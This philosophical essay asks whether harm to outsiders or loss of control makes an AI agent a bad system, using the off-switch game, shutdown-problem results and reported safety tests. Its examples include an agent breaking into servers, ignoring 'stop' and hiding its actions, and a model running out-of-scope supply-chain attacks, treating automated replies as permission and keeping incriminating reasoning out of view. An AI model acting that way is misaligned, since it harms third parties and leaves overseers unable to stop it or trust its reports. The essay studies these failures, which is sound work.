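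De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reply that the argument depends on two assumptions, "complete control" and "self-containedness". The engineer must fully control what the machine does, and must do so through a program that is complete in itself. They reject both assumptions because modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and because many people and tools play a part in making and running it. A program's performance can therefore vary, often for the worse, without any hardware failure or design error. *Computational Intention* supports their rejection of the second assumption, noting that running a program also tests the compilers, operating system and hardware.

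Floridi and colleagues do consider faulty compilers. A compiler is the program that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions. They blame the compiler and, since it is also software, apply the same argument to it. This works if the failure has a single source. But de Haas (2025), summarizing his paper *Can't software malfunction?*, says there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why it failed or who could have foreseen it. Two programs may each do what their designers specified and still fail when used together, because nobody specified how they should interact.

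A simpler doubt is that if we judge a program's function by what its code does, no program can fail to perform its function. In a 2026 article listed on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, De Haas has since defended an account on which a program's function reflects the effect its designer intended. By that standard, the adding program's function is to multiply, and it fails to do so.

This dispute matters a good deal to whoever has to answer for a failure, but it matters less when judging whether a system is good. Floridi and colleagues describe a ballpoint pen whose design makes it write very poorly on most kinds of paper. They would not say that it dysfunctions, since it writes as well as one can expect of that type, "namely, badly", but nobody who needs a pen would call it a good one.

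### A fault that every copy shares

Suppose the developer of the research agent finds that when public pages don't contain the answer, the agent breaks into a server in one run out of 200. Every copy runs the same trained model, so every copy has the same tendency.

No copy does worse than the others, so none of them dysfunctions by Floridi and colleagues' definition. No copy misfunctions on its own either. A single run might, if we treat runs as the counterparts of individual pens, because the other 199 runs do the job without a break-in. But an evaluator should look beyond that run, since the next one has the same chance of going wrong. Floridi and colleagues note that when a whole type misfunctions, its makers have to recall it, not just repair it. Likewise, replacing the copy that broke in with a fresh one wouldn't help. The developer would have to retrain the model or restrict what all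 the copies can do.

Whether the model misfunctions as a type depends partly on how we read the test's first condition, that the side effect is typical. One run in 200 is hardly typical. But elsewhere Floridi and colleagues say that a misfunctioning artefact need only produce the effect "at least occasionally". This looser wording suits AI systems better, because even at that rate, 10,000 such searches would lead to about 50 break-ins, enough to matter to the people who run the servers.

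The fault is also less clearly a design error than in the adding program, where we could point to the wrong symbol somebody typed. Nobody writes an instruction telling a model to break into servers. The developer chooses data and a scoring rule, and a training procedure then adjusts a vast number of numerical settings. De Haas and Houkes discuss software in general, but their objection to "complete control" seems even stronger for trained models. It is also doubtful that a model is self-contained, since the prompt and the available tools affect how it behaves. One could still blame the design if, say, the developer rewarded correct figures and never checked how the agent got them.

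We can grade the model without settling that. Franssen says that "malfunctioning" hardly ever applies to a type, but that "good" and "poor" do, depending on what a typical specimen is like. Saying that the agent malfunctioned suggests that another copy would have behaved better. It is more accurate to call it a poor type of research agent, if break-ins count against it at all.

### Harm to the user and harm to other people

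The overheating camera burns its owner, and the oven scorches its owner's floor. Franssen's formulas can handle such cases without appealing to morality, because nearly everyone has a self-interested reason to avoid being burnt. Hansson's vibrating motor, leaking pen and thumb-sparing hammer are similar. A car's exhaust is different because most of the people who breathe it are outside the car.

Sometimes harm to others also becomes a problem for the user. The economist may be unable to cite a figure that came from a break-in, and the agency may complain to her employer. She then has her own reason to want a different agent, and we can call this one poor without mentioning the agency's interests. A company that wants its agent to be good at research has the same kind of reason to prevent break-ins.

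But this depends on somebody noticing the harm and being able to do something about it. The man whose agent removed a stranger from the gym's waitlist moved up a place, and the stranger might never have found out why she lost hers. The law may not help either. Schneier's *On IoT Devices and Software Liability* quotes the abstract of a law article on smart devices that attackers use against other people. According to the abstract, the devices' users can generally seek redress through data protection legislation, but third parties have no equivalent route. If a user never faces consequences for the harm, she has no self-interested reason to avoid it.

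Franssen doesn't think moral reasons fill this gap, at least not as part of what "malfunctioning" means. He accepts that people ought not to use artefacts in ways that put others at risk, and that designers share this responsibility. But he finds no general connection between how well a thing serves its purpose and the moral reasons for or against using it. Killing one's neighbour with a knife is wrong whether the knife is good or bad, and a malfunctioning tool need not be more dangerous to bystanders than one that works.

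The knife example shows that a good tool can do terrible things when someone misuses it, but it is less helpful for thinking about side effects. The murderer chose to harm someone, whereas the economist asked an ordinary question and the harm came from how the agent answered it. A closer comparison is a knife whose blade sometimes flies off and hits a person across the table while its owner is slicing bread.

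### A poor system and a bad one

Peter Geach argued in *Good and Evil* (1956) that "good" and "bad" are attributive adjectives, which means that their meaning depends on the noun they describe. A red car is red and is a car. We can't split "a small elephant" in the same way, because a small elephant is a large animal. "Good" works like "small", since a good burglar isn't someone who is good and also a burglar.

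This means we can't conclude that the research agent is a bad AI system just because it is an AI system and what it did was bad. The same reasoning would make a small elephant a small animal. The agent may still be a bad AI system, but only if the standards for that kind of system rule out such behaviour, and Geach's point doesn't establish whether they do.

G. H. von Wright's *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963) calls the goodness of something that serves its purpose well, like a sharp knife, "instrumental goodness" and distinguishes it from moral goodness. Franssen's *The Goodness and Kindhood of Artefacts* (2013) reports von Wright's observation that such judgments are more often comparative, as when we call one knife better than another. Franssen suggests that we could set a minimum standard and call a knife simply "good" when we mean "good enough". He also insists that the thing be good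 *as* a member of its kind. A rock may be good for cracking nuts, but that doesn't make it a good nutcracker or a good rock.

In the same chapter, Franssen says that an artefact's qualities give people reasons to use it given their "reasonable" goals. Landmines are made to do harm, and if we think that nobody has a reasonable goal that they serve, this restriction to reasonable goals may explain why people balk at the phrase "a good landmine". The restriction doesn't help with the research agent, because finding out what a government spent is a reasonable goal and the agent's harm is a side effect of pursuing it.

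Franssen also criticises artefacts on moral grounds. In his 2006 essay, he allowed that a public litter basket can be morally good and that unleaded petrol is morally better than leaded petrol. Unlike the judgment about the drill, these don't depend on what any particular person wants. In *The Good, the Bad, the Ugly… and the Poor* (2014), he argues that an artefact can be morally bad because of its design, whatever people do with it. Something is bad in this sense if we have reasons to get rid of it or fight it. For him, an instrument of torture is bad even when nobody is using it, unless it is so badly designed that it couldn't hurt anybody. He also considers someone who builds the torture machine from Kafka's story "In the Penal Colony" out of curiosity or admiration for the story. The builder might say that the machine isn't bad because they had no bad intention, but Franssen thinks we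 would find the motive perverse.

He uses "poor" for an artefact that serves its purpose badly and "bad" for one that is morally bad. English speakers don't keep to this distinction, but it is useful for AI. A program that defrauds pensioners efficiently is bad even though it works well, while a clumsy spelling checker is merely poor. When people argue about whether the research agent is a "bad system", some may mean that it is poor at research and others that the world would be better off without it.

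It is less clear whether the research agent is bad in Franssen's sense. Nobody designed it to break in, so it is more like leaded petrol than an instrument of torture. Leaded petrol was good for engines but harmed people who breathed the fumes, though that was never its purpose. By that comparison, the agent would be morally worse than one that gets its figures from a library, but it might still be good at research.

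### Where the argument needs a moral premise

We can now set out the argument from "it harms others" to "it is a bad research agent" one step at a time.

1. When people use the agent as its maker intended, it sometimes harms people who are not using it.
2. A developer could have avoided this harm without making the agent much less useful.
3. Everyone has a reason not to cause such harm, whether or not they care about the people who suffer it.
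4. Reasons of this kind belong to the standards for a good research agent.
5. The agent is therefore a bad research agent.

The first two steps are questions of fact, though they require some judgment about what counts as harm and as "much less useful". The third is the moral premise, and the argument fails without it or some substitute. If only the user's interests mattered, the gym agent would have done nothing wrong as long as its user was happy with third place.

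Franssen accepts something like the third step, because he says that people ought not to put others at risk, but he would not accept the fourth as a general rule. He can therefore say that an agent is good at its job and that nobody should use it, as defenders of the separate-dimension view do. Floridi and colleagues seem to accept both steps, because they would count a car's exhaust as a misfunction once it becomes avoidable. Hansson's negative criterion makes no exception for effects on outsiders, so it appears to include them, though he doesn't argue for this. The constitutive view needs both steps. Someone who holds the threshold view can limit the fourth to serious harm, so an occasional nuisance to strangers would not stop an agent from being good.

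In some cases custom can replace the moral premise. Headlamps that dazzle oncoming drivers may give their own driver a superb view of the road, but people who know about headlamps would still call them bad. They don't need to argue about ethics first, because we have long expected headlamps not to dazzle others. That expectation no doubt arose at least in part for moral reasons, but anyone can now apply it without revisiting those reasons.

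Research agents are too new to have such a settled standard. Because they do the job of human researchers, we could hold them to the same standard, which rules out breaking into servers to get figures. This seems a fair argument, and it is the best support for the constitutive view in this case. But it is about how we *ought* to judge these systems, so the economist can reject it without misusing the word "good". She would then have to explain why we should judge a system that can enter other people's servers only by what it does for the person who sent it there.

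## Decide whether loss of control makes it a bad system

The economist may not mind that her agent broke into a server, but she would probably mind being unable to stop it. Suppose she is watching the log, sees the agent sending instructions through the agency's reporting form, and types "stop", but the agent carries on until it has the figure. The figure is correct, but she wanted the search to end more than she wanted the answer. She can complain even if she doesn't care about the agency, so her complaint doesn't depend on the moral premise behind the argument from harm to others.

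### Control and the purpose of an instrument

Her complaint suggests that controllability is tied to function more closely than safety is. We can set out the argument in four steps.

1. An AI agent is an instrument, which people use to get what they want.
2. What they want may change while the agent is working, and their instructions may never have expressed it fully.
3. If they can't stop or redirect the agent, it will keep following instructions that no longer match what they want.
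4. An agent that its users can't stop or redirect is therefore a worse instrument than one they can, even if both always finish the task.

In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) defend machines that refuse some orders, but even they start from the idea that machines "exist to ultimately do our bidding".

The argument doesn't apply equally to all instruments. Nobody can stop a bullet or a lit firework, but either may still be good. Each does one predictable thing and finishes in moments, so the user has all the control she needs when she decides whether to use it. An agent that works for six hours with open internet access makes thousands of choices after its user's last instruction. The longer an instrument acts and the more it decides along the way, the more its usefulness depends on whether the user can step in.

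Another problem is that the argument from instrumentality supports the user's own control, but controllability as defined here concerns *authorised* people, who may not include the user. If the developer halts the economist's agent against her wishes, she loses the use of her instrument, however good the developer's reasons. To show that an agent is better for being under the control of its developer or a regulator as well, we have to appeal to other people's interests, which again requires the moral premise.

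### Aircraft handling and nuclear weapons

Test pilots have long treated control as the first thing to settle about an aircraft. According to Rotor & Wing's *Flight-Test Icon Takes Last Flight*, pilots' opinions used to be hard to compare because each pilot was unconsciously biased by the other aircraft he had flown. Cooper and Harper (1969), in *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities*, gave them a common scale from 1, the best, to 10, the worst. The pilot arrives at a rating by answering up to three questions about a particular task:

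1. Is the aircraft controllable? If not, it gets a 10.
2. Can the pilot achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload? If not, the rating is between 7 and 9.
3. Is the aircraft satisfactory without improvement? If not, the rating is between 4 and 6, and if so, between 1 and 3.

A pilot who answers no to the first question never gets to the second, so precision can't make up for a loss of control. Because the scale rates only handling, an aircraft rated 10 may still have excellent range. But nobody can use that range if the pilot loses control, which is the argument from instrumentality applied to aircraft.

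Workload matters for AI too. Harper and Cooper point out in their 1984 lecture, *Handling Qualities and Pilot Evaluation*, that pilots compensate for an aircraft's faults, so two aircraft may perform a task equally well even though one is exhausting to fly. Likewise, if two research agents returned the same number of correct figures, a score based on the figures alone would rate them equally, even if a supervisor had to bring one back to its task every few minutes.

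Designers made the F-16 fighter aerodynamically unstable on purpose, and a pilot can fly it only because a computer constantly adjusts the control surfaces. An AI model may similarly ignore the word "stop" but run inside a program that cuts off its tools when a supervisor presses a button. People can then control the product even though the model alone is hard to control. The context view is most convincing here, because whether anybody can halt an agent depends so much on what surrounds the model.

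Nuclear weapons show that a system can be controllable without being harmless. American designers follow a requirement called "always/never", under which a weapon must always detonate when the proper authority orders it and must never detonate otherwise. In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, set numerical limits for part of the "never" requirement. Before a warhead receives its arming signal, the chance that a component fault causes a nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident in abnormal conditions such as a fire or a crash.

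People may hesitate to call a warhead good, as they do with landmines, but an engineer can still call one well made. A warhead that might go off in its own depot is badly made, even though its purpose is to destroy things. So even when harm is the purpose, we expect it to happen only when the people in charge decide. One could say that the government imposed the numerical limits on accidents to keep people safe, but the limits also make the warhead a better instrument, because one that blows up its owner's base has failed its owner as well as the neighbours.

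The requirement can also get in the way of legitimate use. A lock that opens only with a code keeps a thief from using the weapon, but it may also lock out a legitimate crew that never receives the code. The requirement doesn't extend to stopping a weapon in flight, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Like the bullet, the missile makes no new choices in flight.

### The off-switch game

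*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a mathematical version of this argument. It examines whether a robot designed only to benefit a person would have any reason to leave its off switch working.

The robot is considering one action and isn't sure whether the person would be better off for it. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's payoff is whatever the outcome is worth to *her*, and switching off is worth 0.

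Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. If the robot acts, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it waits, and she knows which case she is in and makes no mistakes, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The robot does better for her by leaving the switch alone, and the extra 6 is the expected loss that her veto prevents.

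Now suppose that she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. The value of waiting becomes

$$0.7 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.3 \times 20 \times e = 7 - 13e$$

This falls below 1, the value of acting, once *e* exceeds 6/13, or about 0.46, so she would have to be almost as unreliable as a coin toss before the robot did better by bypassing her.

The limit depends heavily on how confident the robot is. In general, if the action has a probability $p$ of gaining her $G$ and a probability $q = 1-p$ of costing her $L$, and acting is at least as good as switching off, then acting beats waiting when

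$$e > \frac{qL}{pG + qL}$$

The top of the fraction is the expected loss that a perfect veto would prevent. The bottom adds the expected gain that she could throw away by mistake. With the gain still at 10 and the loss at 20, the results are:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a person who makes no mistakes | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
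| 0.70 | 1 | 7 | about 46% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | about 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | about 2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the person never errs, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. They compare this to the value of information, since the robot learns something about what she wants from her choice. They also consider a person whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, which is more realistic than a fixed *e*. Similarly, the robot then has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain and more reason to act when the person errs more.

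In the first example, control is worth 6 to the user herself, without considering anyone else's safety. A robot that disabled its off switch would be worse at its only purpose. This matters for the verdict because people often describe control as something that reduces performance.

But in the game, the switch is valuable only for its results. If the person errs too often, a robot that ignores her is better by the same calculation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool to offer the child a big red off switch. The claim that being stoppable is part of being a good agent, even when stopping it would be a mistake, needs a further argument.

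### What the game assumes

One such argument concerns whose probabilities the robot uses. Suppose it puts the chance that the action is good at 0.95 when the evidence supports only 0.7, and the person errs 20% of the time. By the robot's estimate it should act, because waiting is better only if the person errs less than 9.5% of the time. But on the evidence, acting is worth 1 and waiting is worth 7 − 13 × 0.2 = 4.4. Relying on its own estimate therefore leaves the person 3.4 worse off, and it does so in just the cases where a working switch is most useful.

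*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) focuses on this difficulty. The off-switch game was attractive because nobody knows how to write down exactly what people value, and a robot that always defers doesn't need a perfect description. If the robot allows for misleading signals from people, whether it defers depends on its starting probabilities, which are presumably just as hard to get right.

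In his example, an assistant called Rob can either book a hotel for Alice at once or ask her first. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants. Because asking adds at most 0.5, Rob does better not to ask if the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%. Her answer could be misleading because the message is garbled or because she deceives herself about what she wants.

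Neth adds that deferring isn't the same as learning. An agent can have good reason to listen to people without having any reason to obey them. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and then do as it liked, hearing it would never make the expected result worse, but at an error rate of 2%, Rob would book the hotel whatever she said.

The game also assumes that the person knows as much as the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption in an example about deleting files. A user has either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. Her assistant has a piece of code that is equally likely to suit either version, and only the assistant knows which. Code that suits version 1.0 is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Code that suits version 2.0 is worth −5 on version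 1.0, which it crashes, and 5 on version 2.0.

If the assistant always waits for permission, the user's best policy is to approve only when she has version 2.0, which gives an average of (5 − 1) / 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. So an assistant can sometimes do better by bypassing the user, even when it shares her goals and she makes no errors.

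However, the user is at a disadvantage here only because the assistant can't tell her which code it has. If it could, she would approve old code on the old system and new code on the new one, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. That beats 7/4 and leaves every decision with her. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that one party can safely make all the decisions if the other can pass on everything it has observed. Partial communication is less dependable, and they show that adding some can even make the assistant defer less. This gives an evaluator reason to look for a truthful log of what the system observed, as well as a stop button.

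Other assumptions have also drawn criticism. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and human error, arguing that the patterns in the original are typically unrealistic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves note that the robot in their model learns what the person wants only from her choice. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. Neth also observes that nothing in the architecture of today's language models obviously corresponds to the decision rules in these off-switch models. The game shows why a well-designed instrument might keep its switch, but it isn't evidence that the economist's agent will stop when she types the command.

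### Good doctors are not obedient

If controllability means obedience, it seems a poor standard for skilled work. A good doctor won't prescribe antibiotics for a cold just because a patient insists, and a good accountant won't falsify the books for her employer. If a research agent does the job of a human researcher, perhaps we should evaluate it on its judgment rather than its obedience.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a mathematical version of the objection in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). In their model, a person repeatedly gives orders, and the robot uses them to estimate what she values. If the estimate is good, a robot that sometimes disobeys in order to act on it can do better than her orders, which a robot that always obeys can never do. They prove that always obeying is the best policy only if the person always gives the best order.

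They still recommend that designers err on the side of obedience for now, because the robot's estimate may be wrong. If its model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot disobeys more than it should and may do worse than one that simply follows orders.

The objection is much weaker once we distinguish being obedient from being stoppable. A stoppable agent stops what it is doing when an authorised person tells it to, but unlike an obedient agent, it may refuse orders to do something. A good doctor stops treatment when a competent patient withdraws consent, even if she thinks the patient is making a mistake. A good accountant refuses to falsify the books, but she still leaves if the firm dismisses her. We would think much less of either of them if she carried on anyway.

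*The shutdown problem* (2024) sets out requirements for an agent that allows shutdown but need not obey every order. The agent should shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, should not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. But the paper also proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether anyone presses the button, which makes it hard to build an agent that meets these requirements.

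Slavkovik and colleagues try to say when a user should be able to override a machine's refusal. Their clearest case is a robot guide dog whose blind owner says "go" when the light is green but a driver is running the red. The owner should not be able to force the dog to move. In general, they would let a user overrule a refusal that protects only her, as when a surgeon judges a risky approach necessary and a medical robot objects, but not one that protects other people. They would also let a user force a machine to break the law if she understands what she is doing and accepts liability. That is hard to reconcile with protecting other people, because many laws exist to protect them, and accepting liability does little for a stranger who loses her place on a gym's waitlist.

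All these refusals leave the machine doing less than the user wants. Stopping also means doing less, so a duty to stop seldom conflicts with a duty to refuse. The two can conflict when stopping is dangerous. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) imagines a passenger who says "Please stop the car!" to a self-driving car. A car that obeys literally stops in the middle of the highway. Another pulls over at the first safe place, and a third drives to a rest stop because it infers that the passenger needs a toilet. A fourth gives no weight to orders and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would be good for him.

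The second car seems the right model for a stoppable system. It ends the journey because the passenger told it to, and uses its judgment only to decide how to stop safely. A surgeon told to stop will also close the wound first. Designers can specify in advance what counts as a safe stop and how long it may take, so that this allowance doesn't become an excuse to keep going. The economist's agent could close its connections and save its log within seconds, so it has no comparable reason to finish the search.

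### Why a well-behaved agent still needs a stop

Someone may reply that a good agent wouldn't have needed stopping, because it would never have entered the agency's server, and that building such agents would be better than adding switches to worse ones. *Position* (Li, Feng and Sun, May 2026) argues against treating either approach as a substitute for the other. Its definition of controllability is close to the one used here, but also requires the system to keep its ordinary usefulness when nobody is trying to stop or redirect it.

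In their view, alignment shapes how a system behaves by default, while controllability concerns what happens when that default is unsafe or people dispute it. They also require control to persist, because an agent that drops a blocked action but looks for another way to get the same result hasn't stopped in any useful sense.

The argument is strongest when nobody can check the agent's judgment beforehand. If we knew that an agent never made a mistake, a stop button could only do harm, because people would sometimes press it wrongly. We don't know this about present agents, and the overconfident robot shows that an agent's own confidence doesn't establish it. To have an agent stop when it is wrongly sure of itself, we must also require it to stop when it is right. This argument, which the off-switch game left out, holds as long as people can't reliably tell the two cases apart.

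### When the wrong person is in control

Control can also make a system less safe. A program for defrauding pensioners is more dangerous if the fraudster can redirect it whenever the police come close. Yampolskiy argues that keeping people in charge of AI doesn't guarantee safety, because they give contradictory and sometimes malevolent orders, while handing the decisions to a machine removes their control. He concludes that we can't have both safety and control with systems far more intelligent than people.

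Controllability can still be part of what makes an instrument good, despite the fraud case. A system that responds to the fraudster's control is a better instrument for him than one that ignores him, and that gives the rest of us more reason to want it gone.

Yampolskiy's choice between people in control and machines in control is also too coarse for ordinary systems, because designers can give different powers to different people. On many trains, any passenger can pull the emergency handle, but only the driver can drive. A prankster who pulls the handle causes a delay, but could do far more harm at the controls. An AI company could similarly let users, affected outsiders and its own staff pause an agent, and let far fewer people give it new permissions. But a nurse robot that any passer-by could switch off during a cardiac arrest would be a bad system, so the power to stop a system should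 also be restricted when stopping it could kill someone.

### What control costs

Control takes time and makes a system somewhat less useful. In the off-switch game, the robot asks before acting, and asking carries no penalty. But if a research agent takes 2,000 steps and a person needs ten seconds to approve each, approving them all will take her more than five and a half hours. She will probably stop reading the requests long before then, so she will make more errors and much of the benefit of asking her will be lost.

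Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also find that a developer could make a robot defer more by making it less certain of what people want, but that past a certain point this makes the robot less useful. Its usefulness falls more sharply when it has more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. Li and colleagues concede that badly designed controls can block harmless work, but argue that in high-risk settings losing control may do more harm than occasional interruptions. That is plausible for an agent with access to hospital records or bank accounts, but much less plausible for one that suggests films.

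A stop button that people seldom press slows an agent far less than requiring approval at every step, but it works only if somebody notices the problem in time. The gym agent removed the stranger from the waitlist before its user knew it could do that. A developer can therefore require approval only for actions that nobody can undo and rely on the stop button for the rest. The research agent could then read public pages freely, but would have to ask before sending anything unusual to somebody else's server.

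### Which failures count against the agent

"Loss of control" covers several failures, and some reflect worse on the agent than others. If the economist's message sat in a queue until the run had ended, the agent never received it. The product is badly designed, but the same model might stop promptly in another one. If the agent received the message and continued, it is a poor research agent even by her own standards, despite getting the figure right. It would be worse still if the agent hid what it was doing so that she wouldn't intervene, because she could no longer rely on the log to decide when to stop it next time.

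An agent that refuses its user's order to break into a server is still under her control if it stops when told. She may find it less useful for that job, but a human researcher who refused the same order would not be a worse researcher. A stranger's inability to redirect the agent doesn't count against it either.

These judgments support the constitutive view for part of controllability. Being stoppable is part of the standard for agents that work unsupervised for long periods, because their users need it to get what they want. It is less clear how much an agent improves with further control. Once authorised people can stop it promptly and see what it has been doing, more control may only slow the work down, and the threshold view fits better there.

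## When to judge safety separately from performance

An agent that ignores "stop" fails its user, who can call it a poor agent without considering anyone else. The break-in is different because the economist got what she asked for. Defenders of the separate-dimension view would therefore give the agent separate marks for research and safety.

### Working parts in a failed system

Engineers have a practical reason to judge safety separately from performance. A system can do everything its specification requires and still end in disaster. Nancy Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* gives the example of Mars Polar Lander, which NASA launched in January 1999.

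Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor that produced a voltage when the leg touched the ground. The software had to shut down the engines within 50 milliseconds of that signal, or the lander could tip over. The sensors also produced a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers knew about this, but the software requirements didn't describe it, and the programmers didn't allow for it. Nobody knows for certain what happened, but Leveson thinks the software most likely treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines at 40 metres, so the lander hit the ground at 22 metres per second.

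If that explanation is right, no part of the lander broke. The sensors behaved as sensors of that type do, and the software responded to the signal it was programmed to detect. The software arguably fell short of its specification, though, because the requirements included general protection against premature touchdown signals. The explosion of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 is a clearer example. Its guidance computer received an unexpected value and shut down, as its designers intended, because they expected a backup to take over. Backups work well against random hardware faults, but this one had the same design as the main computer, so it also shut down when it received the same value.

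Leveson says that in most of the accidents she studied, the components operated according to their specifications but the combination was disastrous. Testing each component against its specification wouldn't have revealed the problem. Someone had to start from the crash, ask what could shut down the engines too early, and work backwards. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) applies the same distinction to people. Employees who all do their jobs reliably can still make an organisation less safe if those jobs serve a goal other than safety, such as meeting a deadline.

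The research agent could have a perfect reliability record for the same reason. If its specification requires only correct figures, 10,000 correct figures show that it meets the specification but reveal very little about how it treats other people's servers. Having a second copy of the agent check the first may not help much either, since both run the same model and may make the same mistake, as Ariane's two computers did.

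However, Leveson's examples separate safety from reliability, not from quality. Mars Polar Lander had no crew, and its crash destroyed the mission. Its owners wanted it to descend and to survive the descent, so it would be silly to mark the two separately. A single verdict is enough when the harm defeats the system's purpose. Separate marks make more sense when the system achieves its purpose but causes harm outside it.

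### The argument from danger

Suppose the dog next door is strong, alert and inclined to bite visitors. If a neighbour tells you only that it is a bad guard dog, you may assume it sleeps through burglaries and let your child go up to it.

Defenders of the separate-dimension view have the same worry about calling a dangerous AI system "bad". Their argument goes like this:

1. How much harm a system can do depends partly on how competent it is.
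2. People who have to protect themselves from it need to know what it is competent at.
3. Calling the system bad suggests that it lacks competence.
4. The verdict "bad" may therefore hide what these people most need to know.

OpenAI's safety rules treat competence as a hazard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) classifies the model's cybersecurity capability as Critical, which means that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This classification describes what the model can do, whether or not it tends to do it unasked. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists two ways such a model could cause severe harm, both of which get worse with greater skill: malicious people could use it, or it could take unauthorised actions itself.

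The third step is the weakest. "Bad" doesn't always suggest incompetence, since most people would understand why a brilliant surgeon who operates drunk is a bad surgeon. Someone who holds the constitutive view can also say that the agent is bad *because* it breaks into servers so skilfully, which makes both the skill and the danger clear. And "good research agent" alone would mislead the server's administrator at least as much as "bad" would. So the argument doesn't establish what "good" means, but it does show that a one-word verdict in an evaluation report is a poor way to warn people.

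### What a rate of 29.2% measures

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a result in September 2026 that bears on this argument. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI gave OpenAI models a security test and recorded how often they completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it relies on. These attacks were outside the scope of the test. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the still older GPT-5.5 in none, though Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that AISI used a smaller set of tests for GPT-5.5.

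AISI ran the tests in a simulation before Astra's public release and switched off the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the testers also gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts. AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have acted differently after noticing signs that its surroundings weren't real. Even when AISI gave stricter instructions that limited the test to a list of local components and ruled out everything else, Astra occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

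It is tempting to conclude that Astra is more than four times as inclined to misbehave as Sol. But to complete an attack, a model has to attempt one and then succeed:

$$P(\text{completes}) = P(\text{attempts}) \times P(\text{succeeds, given an attempt})$$

The first factor on the right reflects the model's disposition, and the second reflects its skill. The published rates don't show how much each contributes to the difference between Astra and Sol. If both models attempted an attack in 60% of runs, then Astra succeeded in about 49% of its attempts and Sol in about 11%, and the difference is entirely due to skill. If both instead succeeded in 80% of their attempts, then Astra attempted an attack in 36.5% of runs and Sol in about 8%, and the difference is entirely due to disposition. Since a model can't complete more attacks than it attempts, Astra must have attempted one in at least 29.2%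 of runs.

Other tests confirm that Astra is more skilled, but the size of the gap varies. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts at a set of long attack scenarios and Sol in 27%. If the same ratio held in AISI's simulation, Astra would have attempted attacks about twice as often as Sol. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a harder AISI test, in which Astra broke into a simulated company network in every completed run and Sol failed every time. That network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Still, with such a large gap in skill, Sol could attempt more attacks than Astra and complete fewer.

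AISI's transcripts contain more direct but mixed evidence about disposition. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. Eastern Eye reports that in some runs Astra reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

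OpenAI's tests point the other way. In one, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target, which a well-behaved model should leave alone, in the surrounding test equipment. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. The test counts failed attacks as well as successful ones, so it comes closer to measuring disposition. OpenAI was grading its own product, though it warns that a rate of zero here doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. OpenAI reports in the same document that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. A commentary, *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, suggests that some of the behaviour OpenAI presents as better alignment may be a warning sign.

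These results support the argument from danger. It would be misleading to summarise them by calling Astra either better or worse than Sol. An administrator preparing her defences needs to know how skilled the model is, while a developer deciding whether to retrain it needs to know how often it tries.

But these results also count against the simplest version of the view that safety is separate from performance. The rate of 29.2% is a safety result, yet it can get worse just because a model becomes better at hacking. Safety and performance therefore aren't independent, because danger depends on skill as well as disposition. An evaluator can more easily separate skill from disposition, by recording both how often a model attempts a hack and how often it succeeds.

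### Whether safety and capability separate in the data

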